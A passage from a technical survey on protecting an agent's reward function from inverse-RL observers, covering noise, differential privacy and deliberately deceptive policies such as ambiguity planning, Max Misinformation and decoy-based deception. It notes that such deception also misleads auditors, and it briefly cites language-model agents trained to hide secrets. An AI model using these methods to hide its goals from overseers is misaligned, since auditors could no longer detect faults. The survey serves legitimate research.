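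Less has been proved about how quickly an observer learns in these larger environments. Chirra and colleagues bound the observer's error after $n$ recorded runs, but the bound becomes useful only when $n$ exceeds the number of possible policies. A 5 × 5 grid with four actions in each cell has about $10^{15}$ deterministic policies, so the bound cannot explain why ten runs were enough. Belomestny and colleagues take a more promising approach, estimating the policy from the record and then choosing one reward function that fits it. They prove how fast the error shrinks as the record grows, and their result allows for dependence between successive steps in a run.

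Randomising is most useful when the secret changes before an observer can learn it. If the herds move every few months and the park updates its rewards to match, the poacher has to start again each time. Randomising also works when the owner needs to hide only the next action, as when an airport wants to hide its inspection times but everyone knows which terminals are most important. It does little against an observer who also sees the rewards, because that observer needs only one visit to each site. The $\eta = 0.2$ patrol has an 80% chance of visiting all three sites within a week.

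## Adding noise to the reward function

A patrol that randomises its choices reveals a little about its rewards every day, so a poacher who watches for long enough will learn them. Adding noise to the rewards can permanently limit what the poacher learns. The park draws a random number for each site, adds it to the site's true reward, and plans the patrol from the noisy rewards alone. The poacher can then recover only the noisy rewards. *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) studies this defence and uses differential privacy to decide how much noise to add.

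### The guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much the output of a random procedure can depend on a small change in its secret input. What counts as small is up to the designer. Benvenuti and colleagues call two reward functions adjacent if they differ in one entry, by at most $b$. If $b = 1$, rewards of 1, 2, 3 are adjacent to 1, 2, 4 but not to 3, 2, 1. A procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

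$$\Pr[M(r)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(r')\in S] + \delta$$

for every adjacent pair $r$ and $r'$ and every set $S$ of outputs. With $\epsilon = 1$, no set of outputs can be more than 2.72 times as likely under one reward function as under its neighbour, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy.

The Gaussian mechanism meets this standard by adding independent, normally distributed noise to every entry. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

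$$\sigma = \frac{b}{2\epsilon}\Big(Q^{-1}(\delta) + \sqrt{Q^{-1}(\delta)^2 + 2\epsilon}\Big),$$

where $Q^{-1}(\delta)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. For $\delta = 0.01$ this value is 2.33. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $b = 1$, the standard deviation is therefore half of $2.33 + \sqrt{5.41 + 2}$, or 2.52.

Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, which means that no calculation on the output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the secret input again. The park computes the policy from the noisy rewards, the patrol follows that policy, and the poacher uses IRL to estimate the rewards from the patrol's movements. The guarantee therefore covers the policy, the movements, and the estimate, whatever algorithm the poacher uses.

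The privacy guarantee stops applying if the true rewards leak by another route. An eavesdropper who sees the rewards the patrol collects can fit the reward function to them directly. The guarantee also stops applying if the park tests the patrol against the true rewards and draws new noise when it performs badly, because the choice of which draw to keep then depends on the true rewards.

Random actions offer a weaker version of the same protection. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single action drawn from a softmax policy is differentially private without any added noise. For the softmax patrol, the bound is $\epsilon = 2\eta b$, which is 0.4 when $\eta = 0.2$ and $b = 1$. But each further action weakens the guarantee. By the simplest accounting, $\epsilon$ reaches 36 after 90 days, which is too high for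 the guarantee to be meaningful. If the park adds noise once, before planning, $\epsilon$ stays at 1 however long the poacher watches. Zhang and colleagues point out that this stronger protection usually reduces performance.

### A patrol planned from noisy rewards

With noise of standard deviation 2.52, a site worth 3 looks better than a site worth 2 only about 61% of the time. A patrol that goes wherever the noisy reward is highest has a 51% chance of choosing site 3, a 31% chance of choosing site 2 and an 18% chance of choosing site 1, and it then goes to that site every day. Averaged over draws of the noise, it earns 2.32 a day, while a patrol that wanders at random earns 2.

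Drawing new noise every morning would spread this risk, but the patrol would visit the three sites on 18%, 31% and 51% of days. The poacher could learn the ranking by counting visits, as with any other randomised patrol.

To make two reward functions hard to tell apart, the noise has to grow with the straight-line distance between them. Hiding changes of up to $b$ in $k$ entries at once takes $\sqrt{k}$ times as much noise as hiding such a change in one entry. The table shows the effect on the patrol for $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The last column assumes that the poacher knows the rewards are either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1 and sees all three noisy rewards.

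| Change that the guarantee covers | Standard deviation | Site 3 looks better than site 2 | Average daily reward | Poacher guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, by up to 1 | 2.52 | 61% | 2.32 | 71% |
| All three sites, by up to 1 each | 4.37 | 56% | 2.19 | 63% |
| 1, 2, 3 reversed to 3, 2, 1 | 7.14 | 54% | 2.12 | 58% |

Even the first row gives much better protection than the $\eta = 2$ patrol, which let the poacher guess correctly 93% of the time after one day. But it also earns much less than the $\eta = 2$ patrol's 2.85 a day. Strong protection for the whole ranking leaves the patrol little better than a random one.

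### Teams and simulations

Benvenuti and colleagues also consider teams of agents whose rewards feed into a joint reward function, which a central computer uses to plan for everyone. The team can add noise to each agent's rewards before combining them, or to the joint reward function afterwards. For ten agents, with the same $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $b$ as before, the noise needs a standard deviation of 2.52 with the first method and 66,174 with the second.

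The difference is so large because each agent's reward affects many joint entries. If ten patrols each choose among three sites, the joint reward function has 59,049 entries, and one patrol's reward for one site affects 19,683 of them. Noise on the joint function has to hide a change in all of those entries at once. If the agents add noise before sending their rewards, they also don't have to trust the central computer with the true values.

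To measure performance, Benvenuti and colleagues use the "cost of privacy", the difference between the expected total reward with and without the defence. Gohari, Hale and Topcu (2020) had used this measure in *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* for a defence that adds noise to transition probabilities. Benvenuti and colleagues simulated two agents on a 4 × 4 grid, where the reward entry for the goal was 5 and every other entry was −1. When each agent's rewards were made private separately, the loss was about 5% at $\epsilon = 1.3$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ it was 108%, so the total reward fell below zero. Raising the goal's entry to 50 cut this loss to 1.5%.

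These results reflect the size of the goal's reward more than any general ability to protect privacy with little loss of performance. The paper gives $b$ as 2 for the simulations, although its worked probabilities fit $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. With $\delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 1.3$ and either value of $b$, the goal's noisy reward exceeds that of any given other entry at least 95% of the time. The agents lose little because they can still find the goal, but an observer who watches them can find it too, and raising the goal's entry to 50 makes this easier for both.

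Adding noise also doesn't guarantee a minimum reward. For example, the patrol in the first row of the table has an 18% chance of spending the whole season at site 1. *Differentially Private Linear Programming* (Benvenuti, Bialy and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible remedy for problems in which both the objective and the constraints are secret. It adds bounded noise to the constraints, shifted so that each one can only become stricter. Any solution to the noisy problem therefore satisfies the original constraints. In a simulated advertising market with ten groups of web pages and five advertisers, the method's solutions never exceeded a budget, but they lost about 20% of revenue at $\epsilon = 2$.

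Finding the best occupancy measure subject to a reward floor is a linear programme, so this method could in principle guarantee a floor. But it works only if some solution satisfies the constraints for every possible version of the secret data. If the park's rewards could be either 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, no patrol can be sure of earning more than 2, so the floor could not exceed 2.

### Noise during learning

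An agent that learns by trial and error may never have a complete table of rewards for its owner to add noise to. The owner can instead add noise to the calculations that turn rewards into a policy. In *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation*, Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup (2016) did this by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters of the value function that an agent estimates for a fixed policy.

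Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, extended the idea to Q-learning, in which the agent improves its policy as it learns. They wanted to guarantee privacy even when there are infinitely many states, such as every position along a road. Separate noise for each state would then have to grow without limit, so their algorithm adds a random curve to the Q-values for each action. Nearby states receive similar noise, and the algorithm can calculate the curve's height at any new state the agent reaches. It uses the noisy Q-values both to choose actions and to update the network, and draws new curves at set intervals.

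Their guarantee covers any two reward functions whose entries all differ by at most 1. It therefore applies to (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), which Benvenuti and colleagues do not count as adjacent. But their definition of adjacency is narrower than that of Balle, Gomrokchi and Precup, who, according to the paper's NeurIPS (2019) review, also allow the states and actions in the data to change.

Every update uses the rewards again, so the noise needed grows with the square root of the number of updates. Wang and Hegde tested the algorithm on a small example, averaging over ten runs. When they drew new curves at every update and kept the noise parameter below 0.4, the agent usually performed almost as well as one without noise, though it needed more experience. At $\epsilon = 0.45$, two rival methods, one of which added noise to the rewards themselves, did not improve during training. The guarantee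 fails if the agent also uses raw rewards to update a separate policy network, as many modern algorithms do. In that case, the policy network also needs noise.

Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, describe a simpler method for agents that know how their environment works. Value iteration finds the best policy by repeatedly recalculating each state's value from the rewards and the values of the states that might come next. The private version adds Gaussian noise at every recalculation:

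$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big] + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

This step is called a Bellman update. Because each update is noisy, the owner could publish the whole training process and not just the final values.

A third method adds noise to gradients, the adjustments that training makes to a neural network. Developers of private deep learning use it widely, usually to hide a single training example. But Wang and Hegde object that a change in the reward function can alter every example at once. If the park changes the value of site 3, every record of a visit there changes too. Wang and Hegde calculate that the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of examples in each batch. Private reinforcement learning with neural networks is also less developed. Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) wrote in *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* that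 no earlier work had convincingly solved even fairly small problems of this kind.

### The reconstruction test

Prakash and colleagues tested whether these methods stop an observer from reconstructing the reward function. They used 24 maps of the Frozen Lake puzzle, half 5 × 5 and half 10 × 10. On each map they trained eight classes of policy, which combined three learning algorithms with noisy Bellman updates, functional noise or private gradients. They used nine privacy budgets, from $\epsilon = 0.1$ to no privacy, and repeated each combination ten times, for 17,280 runs.

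The observer knew the environment and the policy, and reconstructed the rewards with Ng and Russell's linear programme. Prakash and colleagues then rescaled the true and reconstructed rewards and measured the distance between them in three ways. They also counted the entries that had changed sign.

The reconstruction error was similar whether $\epsilon$ was set for strong privacy, weak privacy or none. Agents trained by value iteration revealed the most about their reward functions and deep Q-networks the least, although the two earned similar returns. Prakash and colleagues conclude that making a policy private does not protect the reward function.

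The test is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise in the private gradients had a standard deviation of 94,229, although the gradients were scaled to a size of about 1. An agent trained with that much noise should have learned almost nothing about its rewards. If the attack does equally well against this agent and an undefended one, it may be recovering little from either. The reconstructed rewards also barely changed between repeated runs, with a variance of around $10^{-19}$, even though the noise was different each time. This suggests that the reconstructions depended more on the map and the linear programme than on what the agent had learned.

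The attack recovered some of the reward function, at least from value iteration. In Prakash and colleagues' examples, the reconstruction shows a wall of obstacles on one map and blocks of rewarding cells on another. But the linear programme is an old method that can return quite different reward functions for the same behaviour, and the distances count harmless reward shaping as error. A stronger attack and a measure such as EPIC might have shown an effect of $\epsilon$ that this test missed.

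Some evidence also suggests that noise can hide rewards. When Chirra and colleagues gave an observer the true occupancy measure of agents trained with functional noise, the recovered rewards had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true ones in Four Rooms and 0.11 in Frozen Lake. However, noise can hide rewards by making the agent perform worse. In Four Rooms, the agent's return varied widely between training runs as Chirra and colleagues increased the noise, which makes it hard to choose a level that protects the rewards without lowering the return too much.

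For the six policy classes with private gradients, the stated $\epsilon$ may also overstate how well the noise protects the reward function. Prakash and colleagues define privacy for reward functions that differ by a distance of at most 1, but they set the noise with a standard tool for private deep learning. Such tools usually measure privacy against a change in one training example, and if this one did, Wang and Hegde's objection applies.

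### What the guarantee protects

Even if the guarantee is valid, an observer who uses the best possible attack may learn what the owner most wants to hide. Suppose the park has 100 sites, one worth 10 and the rest worth nothing. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.52 provides the guarantee with $\epsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $b = 1$. The valuable site has the highest noisy reward 91% of the time. The patrol therefore earns an average of 9.1 a day, and a poacher who follows it once has a 91% chance of finding the animals.

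This does not violate the guarantee, which only makes it hard for the poacher to tell whether the site is worth 10 or 9. Moving the animals to a different site changes two entries by 10 each, which amounts to twenty changes of size 1. Each change multiplies the permitted ratio of probabilities by 2.72, so after twenty the ratio can be about 485 million. To hide the location at $\epsilon = 1$, the park would need noise with a standard deviation of about 36. The patrol would then find the valuable site only about 2% of the time, compared with 1% if it chose at random.

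Chirra and colleagues object more generally that closeness between entries is the wrong thing to protect, because an observer can learn how policies rank without learning the exact numbers. This criticism applies to the usual choice of neighbours more than to differential privacy itself. The park could define any two reward functions as neighbours, including two with different goals, but the examples above show how much reward it might then have to give up.

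Differential privacy is a better fit when the reward function summarises many people's data and each person's contribution must stay secret. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a way to quantify the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Suppose each site's reward is the average of reports from 100 rangers, every ranger reports on one site, and reports range from 0 to 10. One ranger can change an average by at most 0.1, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is enough for $\epsilon = 1$. A site worth 3 then ranks above one worth 2 in 99.7% of cases. The noise hides each ranger's report and hardly affects the patrol, but the poacher can still learn the ranking of the sites.

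Much of the recent work protects individual records of this kind. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) applies privacy only while fitting a reward model to people's preferences, then derives the policy from that model. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects the individual prompts used to train a language model. Tightening the privacy budget to $\epsilon = 1$ did not measurably reduce performance on the MATH set of mathematics problems, but privacy reduced performance more on a test of common sense. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) protects the record of one training episode, including the rule that selected its rewards. None of these guarantees would stop an observer from learning the finished agent's overall objectives.

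Krishnamurthy hides the utility function directly, by altering a radar's responses so that the true function only just passes the test an adversary would use to identify it. The radar's owner chooses how far to shrink the passing margin, and the method searches for the smallest change in behaviour that achieves this. The protection depends on the adversary using that test, whereas differential privacy holds whichever algorithm the adversary uses.

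In *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation*, Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026) study agents that try to hide their destination. They argue that moving towards a goal inherently reveals it, because an observer can narrow down the possible goals as the agent's path converges on its target. They model the observer's beliefs explicitly and restrict the agent's movements to keep the observer uncertain, while still requiring the agent to track its task.

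He and colleagues train language-model agents with a reward that penalises behaviour from which an observer could tell which of two secrets the agent holds. They prove that the penalty must account for everything the observer sees. A penalty based on only part of this can give the same score to an agent that reveals nothing and one that reveals the secret completely.

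## Choosing misleading actions

Random actions and noisy rewards make an observer less certain. An agent can also try to make the observer confidently wrong. The military strategists Bell and Whaley call these two kinds of deception dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. For example, a ranger patrol can hide the ranking of its three sites by visiting them equally often, or show a false ranking by visiting site 1 more often than site 2, which is worth more.

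### Acting ambiguously

*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang et al., 2021) studies an agent that tries to hide its destination for as much of a trip as possible. The observer knows the candidate reward functions, one for each possible destination, but not which is real. The paper's ambiguity model chooses actions that fit several candidates at once.

The agent starts with Q-values for every candidate. For each candidate $r_i$, it adds up how far its actions so far have fallen short of the best ones:

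$$\Delta_i = \sum_{(s,a)}\Big[Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')\Big].$$

This sum is zero if the trip so far is perfect for that candidate and negative otherwise. The agent assumes that the observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate, multiplies it by $e^{\Delta_i}$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The agent then takes the action that gives this distribution the highest entropy, considering only actions that bring the agent closer to its real goal.

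Suppose the patrol is heading for site 3 and the poacher initially thinks all three sites are equally likely. The direct path to site 3 would be a detour of 2 units for a patrol going to either of the other sites. If the patrol takes it, the poacher gives site 3 a probability of 0.79, and the entropy falls to 0.67. A path up the middle is a detour of 1 unit whichever site the patrol is going to. The probabilities stay equal and the entropy stays at 1.10, so the patrol goes up the middle. A detour that is the same size for every destination reveals nothing about where the patrol is going, because it lowers every $\Delta_i$ by the same amount.

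The agent can zigzag if it tries to look ambiguous between all the destinations. The model therefore drops a false destination once the agent starts moving away from it. Eventually only the real one remains, and the agent goes straight there.

Liu and colleagues tested the ambiguity model on grid maps with software that estimates an agent's destination. They compared the probability the software assigned to the true destination with that of the most likely false one, averaged over the trip. The true destination led by 24 percentage points when the agent was honest and by 16 when it used the model. The model weakened the observer's inference but didn't usually reverse it. Another model, which rewards the agent for behaving irrationally, cut the lead to about 1 point at its strongest setting, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

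Liu and colleagues also recruited 69 people online and told them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The participants saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a route and estimated where it would end. After 25% they did little better than chance, even with honest agents. The deceptive agents fooled them more often on maps with five possible destinations than on maps with three. With three destinations and 75% of the route visible, participants were more accurate with the ambiguity model than with the honest agent, by less than 3 percentage points, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. The participants earned $4 for about 12 minutes' work, so a motivated adversary might have done better.

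### Training without a model of the environment

Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values for their grid maps from a known model of the environment. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity model works badly when the agent has to learn these values by trial and error. The method trains a separate honest agent for each destination, and these agents mostly explore the direct routes. The deceptive route runs between those routes, through places that none of the honest agents has explored much, so the Q-values there are inaccurate. As a result, the deceptive agent sometimes makes moves that neither deceive the observer nor bring the agent closer to its goal.

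Their alternative, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains the agents for all the destinations together. Each agent proposes an action, and DEAM discards those that make too little progress towards the real goal, then usually picks the most ambiguous of the rest. All the agents learn from every step, whichever one proposed it. Early choices are fairly random so that one agent's inaccurate Q-values do not dominate. DEAM also works when actions are continuous, such as a speed and a direction.

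On the grid maps, DEAM's routes were about 1.1 times as long as the direct route, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained without a map. DEAM was about as deceptive as the version with exact Q-values.

Lewis and Miller also had the agents carry cargo past a simulated pirate, which heads for the destination it predicts is most likely and tries to catch the agent there. On the grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and DEAM in 54.0%. It caught the ambiguity model in 57.1% of trials with exact Q-values and in 79.5% without them.

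The gain over honesty is modest for two reasons. Some detours lower the pirate's confidence in the real destination but still leave it as the most likely one, so the pirate keeps going the same way while the agent loses time. Others convince the pirate of a false destination that lies on the pirate's way to the real one. A deceptive move helps only if it changes what the adversary does, and DEAM does not account for the pirate's position.

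### Observers who learn from each trip

All these observers use a fixed method, but an observer could also learn from repeated detours. A poacher who follows the patrol for a season might notice that it always starts up the middle path before turning towards site 3, and then use that detour to predict where it is going.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test agents against an observer of this kind in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*. On each trip, a neural network predicts the destination from the first part of the route. It then updates using the whole route and the true destination.

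Existing deceptive methods become less effective under these conditions because the agent plans for a single encounter, so it keeps using the same tricks while the observer learns to recognise them.

If the agent sees the observer's prediction after each trip and is penalised for being predictable, it adapts only after the observer has improved and falls further behind with each trip. Cao and colleagues propose Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP), which also adapts after each trip but adds a slower update every few trips. The slower update uses the record of how the observer has been learning to change the policy from which the agent starts adapting. In grid-world tests, DeMP continued to deceive the observer without making its routes much less efficient than those of other methods.

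DeMP relies on feedback that few real agents would get. For example, a poacher does not tell the patrol which site he expected it to visit. DeMP also protects only the destination of the current trip. The observer learns the true destination afterwards, so a poacher who records where each trip ends will find out which site the patrol prefers.

### Max Misinformation

Chirra and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on deceptive routes, and design a defence for an observer who watches many complete runs. Their Max Misinformation algorithm gives the agent an anti-reward, $r^-$, which is high for actions that the optimal policy avoids. The agent collects as much anti-reward as it can while still meeting a reward floor:

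$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r^-]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\ge E_{\min}.$$

This method replaces the entropy term in intentional randomisation with a preference for bad actions. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ again enforces the floor on reward, so the agent in effect maximises $\lambda r + r^-$, where $r^-$ represents the preference for bad actions. If the environment is known, the problem is a linear programme.

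One anti-reward is $-\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is a nearly optimal policy with a little randomness. For the patrol's three sites, worth 1, 2 and 3, it is about 4.15, 2.15 and 0.15. Another kind compares occupancy measures. In one version, the algorithm starts with a random policy, divides how often that policy takes each action by how often the optimal policy does, and uses the ratios as the anti-reward. It then finds the best policy for that anti-reward and repeats the comparison. For the patrol, the first ratios are about 21, 2.8 and 0.4.

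Suppose the park sets a floor of 2.5 a day. With the ratios as the anti-reward, the best patrol visits sites 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies of 0.25, 0 and 0.75. This patrol averages exactly 2.5 a day. A poacher who infers a site's value from how often it is visited will think site 1 is better than site 2.

The logarithmic anti-reward falls by 2 whenever the true reward rises by 1, so every patrol with an average true reward of 2.5 has the same average anti-reward, 1.15. The misleading patrol therefore scores no better than visiting sites 2 and 3 equally often, or than the softmax patrol with frequencies of 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62, which reveals the whole ranking.

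The same tie arises in larger problems if $\pi^*$ is exactly the best policy for a mixture of reward and entropy. The logarithm of such a policy equals the scaled reward plus potential-based shaping, so using its negative as a reward ranks all policies in the reverse of their true order. Maximising it means earning as little true reward as the floor allows. Many policies earn that amount, and details of the calculation determine which one the agent adopts and therefore how much it reveals.

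### What the floor reveals

Meeting the floor reveals some information about the rewards, whichever anti-reward the park uses. The patrol earns at most 2 on days when it isn't at site 3, so it can average 2.5 only by visiting site 3 at least half the time. Therefore no other site can look better than site 3, although site 2 can look equally good.

The patrol's average daily reward is 2 plus the fraction of days it visits site 3 minus the fraction it visits site 1. To make site 1 look better than site 3, the patrol would have to visit site 1 more often than site 3, and it would then earn less than the 2 a day it could get by wandering at random. It can do better than random only by visiting site 3 more often than site 1, which the poacher can see.

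The false ranking of sites 1 and 2 also depends on the poacher not knowing the method. A poacher who knows that the sites are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and that the park uses the ratio anti-reward with this floor, can work out the complete ranking. The site with 75% of the visits must be the best, the one with 25% the worst, and the unvisited one in between.

### Tests of Max Misinformation

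Chirra and colleagues gave MCE-IRL the true occupancy measure of agents trained with Max Misinformation and of agents trained with functional noise. Each cell shows the correlation and then the EPIC distance between the recovered and true rewards. Lower correlations and higher distances mean better protection.

| Environment | Functional noise | Logarithmic anti-reward | Occupancy anti-reward |
|---|---|---|---|
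| Random decision processes | 0.31, 0.58 | 0.30, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.39 |
| Four Rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.09, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.69 | 0.22, 0.62 |
| Frozen Lake, 5 × 5 | 0.11, 0.67 | 0.05, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.57 |

The logarithmic anti-reward did about as well as functional noise in random decision processes and slightly better in the other two environments. The occupancy anti-reward did worse than noise in all three. The stronger argument for Max Misinformation over noise is that it lets the owner set a minimum reward.

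Max Misinformation usually beat intentional randomisation by a wider margin. In the 9 × 9 Four Rooms, the correlation fell from 0.77 with randomisation to between 0.05 and 0.18, depending on the anti-reward. It also protected the rewards better against IQ-Learn given ten recorded runs. Chirra and colleagues write that Max Misinformation did better in every environment, but their figures for network defence show the opposite, with a correlation of 0.09 for randomisation and 0.22 or 0.46 for Max Misinformation.

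The results also varied with the choice of anti-reward. Across eight versions based on occupancy measures, the correlation in random decision processes ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, and no version was best everywhere. An owner would have to test several versions against a simulated observer without knowing which method the real observer will use.

Chirra and colleagues also tested two observers who suspect deception. Both group the places the agent visits into clusters, assuming that some contain the real targets and others are decoys. One runs IRL on the most visited cluster and the other on a cluster chosen at random. Both did worse than ordinary IRL. This is limited evidence of robustness, because neither observer uses knowledge of how the agent chooses its decoys, and that knowledge gave the poacher the full ranking. Even an observer who cannot tell the real targets from the decoys can copy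 the agent's behaviour and earn at least the floor.

Max Misinformation can also make individual actions easy to predict, since an agent that maximises a fixed reward gains little from randomising. The owner can train several misleading policies and pick one at random before each run. Every policy meets the floor, so the mixture does too. Adding randomness to a single policy's actions requires less training, but the agent may then fall slightly below the floor.

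### Diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception

An owner may care which false conclusion the observer reaches. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three aims of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to infer any wrong goal, targeted deception leads it to infer a particular wrong goal, and equivocal deception leads it to believe that a real goal and a false one are equally likely.

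Each aim adds a term to the agent's total reward. Let $x$ be the agent's occupancy measure, $x^*$ the honest occupancy measure, and $x_{\text{tar}}$ an occupancy measure that would suggest the chosen false goal. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the deception.

| Aim | Term added to the total reward |
|---|---|
| Diversionary | $+\beta\sum (x-x^*)^2$ |
| Targeted | $-\beta\sum (x-x_{\text{tar}})^2$ |
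| Equivocal | $-\beta\,(\text{visits to real goals} - \text{visits to decoys})^2$ |

Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the share of reward lost in each case, and all three limits grow in proportion to $\beta$. For diversionary deception, the limit is

$$\frac{\beta}{R^*}\Big(\sum (x^*)^2 + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

where $R^*$ is the honest agent's total reward. The owner can choose an acceptable loss and work out the largest $\beta$ that guarantees it.

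The actual loss can jump rather than grow smoothly. In this formula, the occupancy measure omits the factor $1-\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the patrol's frequencies add up to 10 and its honest reward is 30. If $\beta$ is below 0.05, the best diversionary patrol still goes to site 3 every day and deceives nobody. Just above 0.05, it switches to site 2 every day and loses a third of its reward, which is almost exactly the limit. It jumps because the bonus grows with the square of the distance from honest behaviour, so a small change adds little to it.

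Kim and colleagues simulated a network with five agents, some doing real work and others acting as decoys, and had an adversary use IRL to try to pick out a real one. With one real agent and a neural-network version of maximum entropy IRL, the adversary chose correctly in all 100 runs for $\beta$ up to 0.3 and in none at 0.4. Stronger deception did not always work better, since at $\beta = 0.9$ the adversary was right in 42 runs, about twice as often as by guessing.

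Even a score of zero can help an adversary who knows about the defence. If the real agent never looks the most important, the adversary can rule out whichever agent does.

All three kinds of deception kept at least 98% of the honest reward, but in this setting the decoys' rewards are only 1% of the real agents', so changing what the decoys do loses almost no reward. The patrol has no such decoys. To make sites 2 and 3 look equally valuable, it has to visit them equally often, which loses a sixth of its reward.

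### Masking a utility function

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry's *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a different form of the radar defence that only just passes an adversary's test. The test comes from revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people value from what they buy at different prices.

Krishnamurthy applies the theory to a radar that divides its resources between targets. In each period $k$, the adversary's drones manoeuvre in a way that sets "prices" $p_k$ for tracking each target accurately. The radar chooses the amounts $c_k$ that maximise its utility within a budget of 1. Afriat's theorem states that some increasing utility function explains all the choices exactly when there are numbers $u_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ such that

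$$u_s - u_k \le \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(c_s-c_k)$$

for every pair of periods $k$ and $s$. Here $u_k$ stands for the utility of the choice in period $k$, and $\lambda_k$ for the value of a little more budget. The inequalities rule out contradictions, such as choosing A when B was cheaper and later choosing B when A was cheaper. A computer can check them with a linear programme, and each solution gives the adversary a candidate utility function.

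Suppose there are two targets and the radar's true utility is $\sqrt{c_1c_2}$. At prices of 1 and 2, the radar chooses amounts of 0.5 and 0.25. When the prices swap, so do the amounts. The utility is 0.354 both times, and the true utility function satisfies both inequalities with 0.088 to spare, which is its margin.

An adversary who wants a single estimate often picks one from the middle of the set of solutions, so a true utility function with a large margin is more exposed. To mask it, the radar solves

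$$\min_{\tilde c}\sum_k \big[U(c_k)-U(\tilde c_k)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k\cdot\tilde c_k\le 1,\quad \text{margin}(\tilde c)\le(1-m)\,\text{margin}(c),$$

where $\tilde c_k$ are the masked choices and $m$ is the degree of masking, from 0 to 1. The margin constraint is not convex, so a solver may find only a locally best answer.

In the example, the radar can reduce the margin to zero by choosing a third of a unit for each target at both sets of prices. Its utility falls to 0.333, a loss of about 6%. Halving the margin lowers utility by 2% or less. However, a radar required to track both targets equally well, whatever the prices, would make exactly the same choices as the masked radar. An adversary who infers this requirement is wrong about the utility function but will predict the radar's choices correctly for as long as the masking continues. This is a serious weakness if secrecy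 is meant to stop the adversary from anticipating the radar and jamming it.

Pattanayak and colleagues study a variant in which the secret is the radar's budget constraint, the limit on its resources. The adversary sends interference that determines how well each waveform performs, so it knows what the radar is trying to maximise. It then tries to infer the limit. To mask it, the radar deliberately departs from its budget by as little as possible.

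Pattanayak and colleagues ran a simulation with 100 periods and six-component waveforms. As they raised the degree of masking from 0.05 to 0.95, the radar had to depart further from its budget. They conclude that small departures greatly impair the adversary's inference, but they measure this by the degree of masking, not by the error in the adversary's estimate. They leave open what happens when the adversary knows the radar is masking.

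### Friendly observers

Misleading behaviour deceives everyone who relies on it, including people the owner would like to inform. A second patrol that watches the first to decide where it is needed would also conclude that site 1 matters more than site 2. An auditor who uses IRL to check what an agent has learned would recover the false preferences and might miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Randomisation is less harmful because it mostly leaves friendly observers uncertain, and they can reduce that uncertainty by observing more.

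The owner can give trusted observers the true reward function privately, but the observers can no longer check it just by watching the agent, because behaviour that seems to contradict it might be a fault or part of the deception. To tell which, an auditor would also need the anti-reward and the floor, and anyone who stole them could use them to see through the deception.

Lewis and Miller argue that an agent's motive determines whether it may deceive others about its goals, and they consider privacy a legitimate motive. They also warn that malicious agents could use the same methods against vulnerable people.

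## Comparison with defences of the agent's observations

A poacher who has learned nothing about the park's rewards can still send the patrol a false report that the road to site 3 has flooded. Misleading actions and noisy rewards don't prevent this. Observation-side defences train the agent so that false readings do as little harm as possible. Most of them assume the attacker knows the agent's policy, and often its rewards too, so they don't rely on secrecy.

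### Smooth policies and trained attackers

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the model that later work builds on. At each step, the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with a false reading $\hat s$, usually within a distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. This $\epsilon$ limits the size of the falsification and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ of differential privacy. The agent acts on the false reading, but the environment and the rewards still depend on the true state.

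They prove that such an attacker can lower the agent's return by at most

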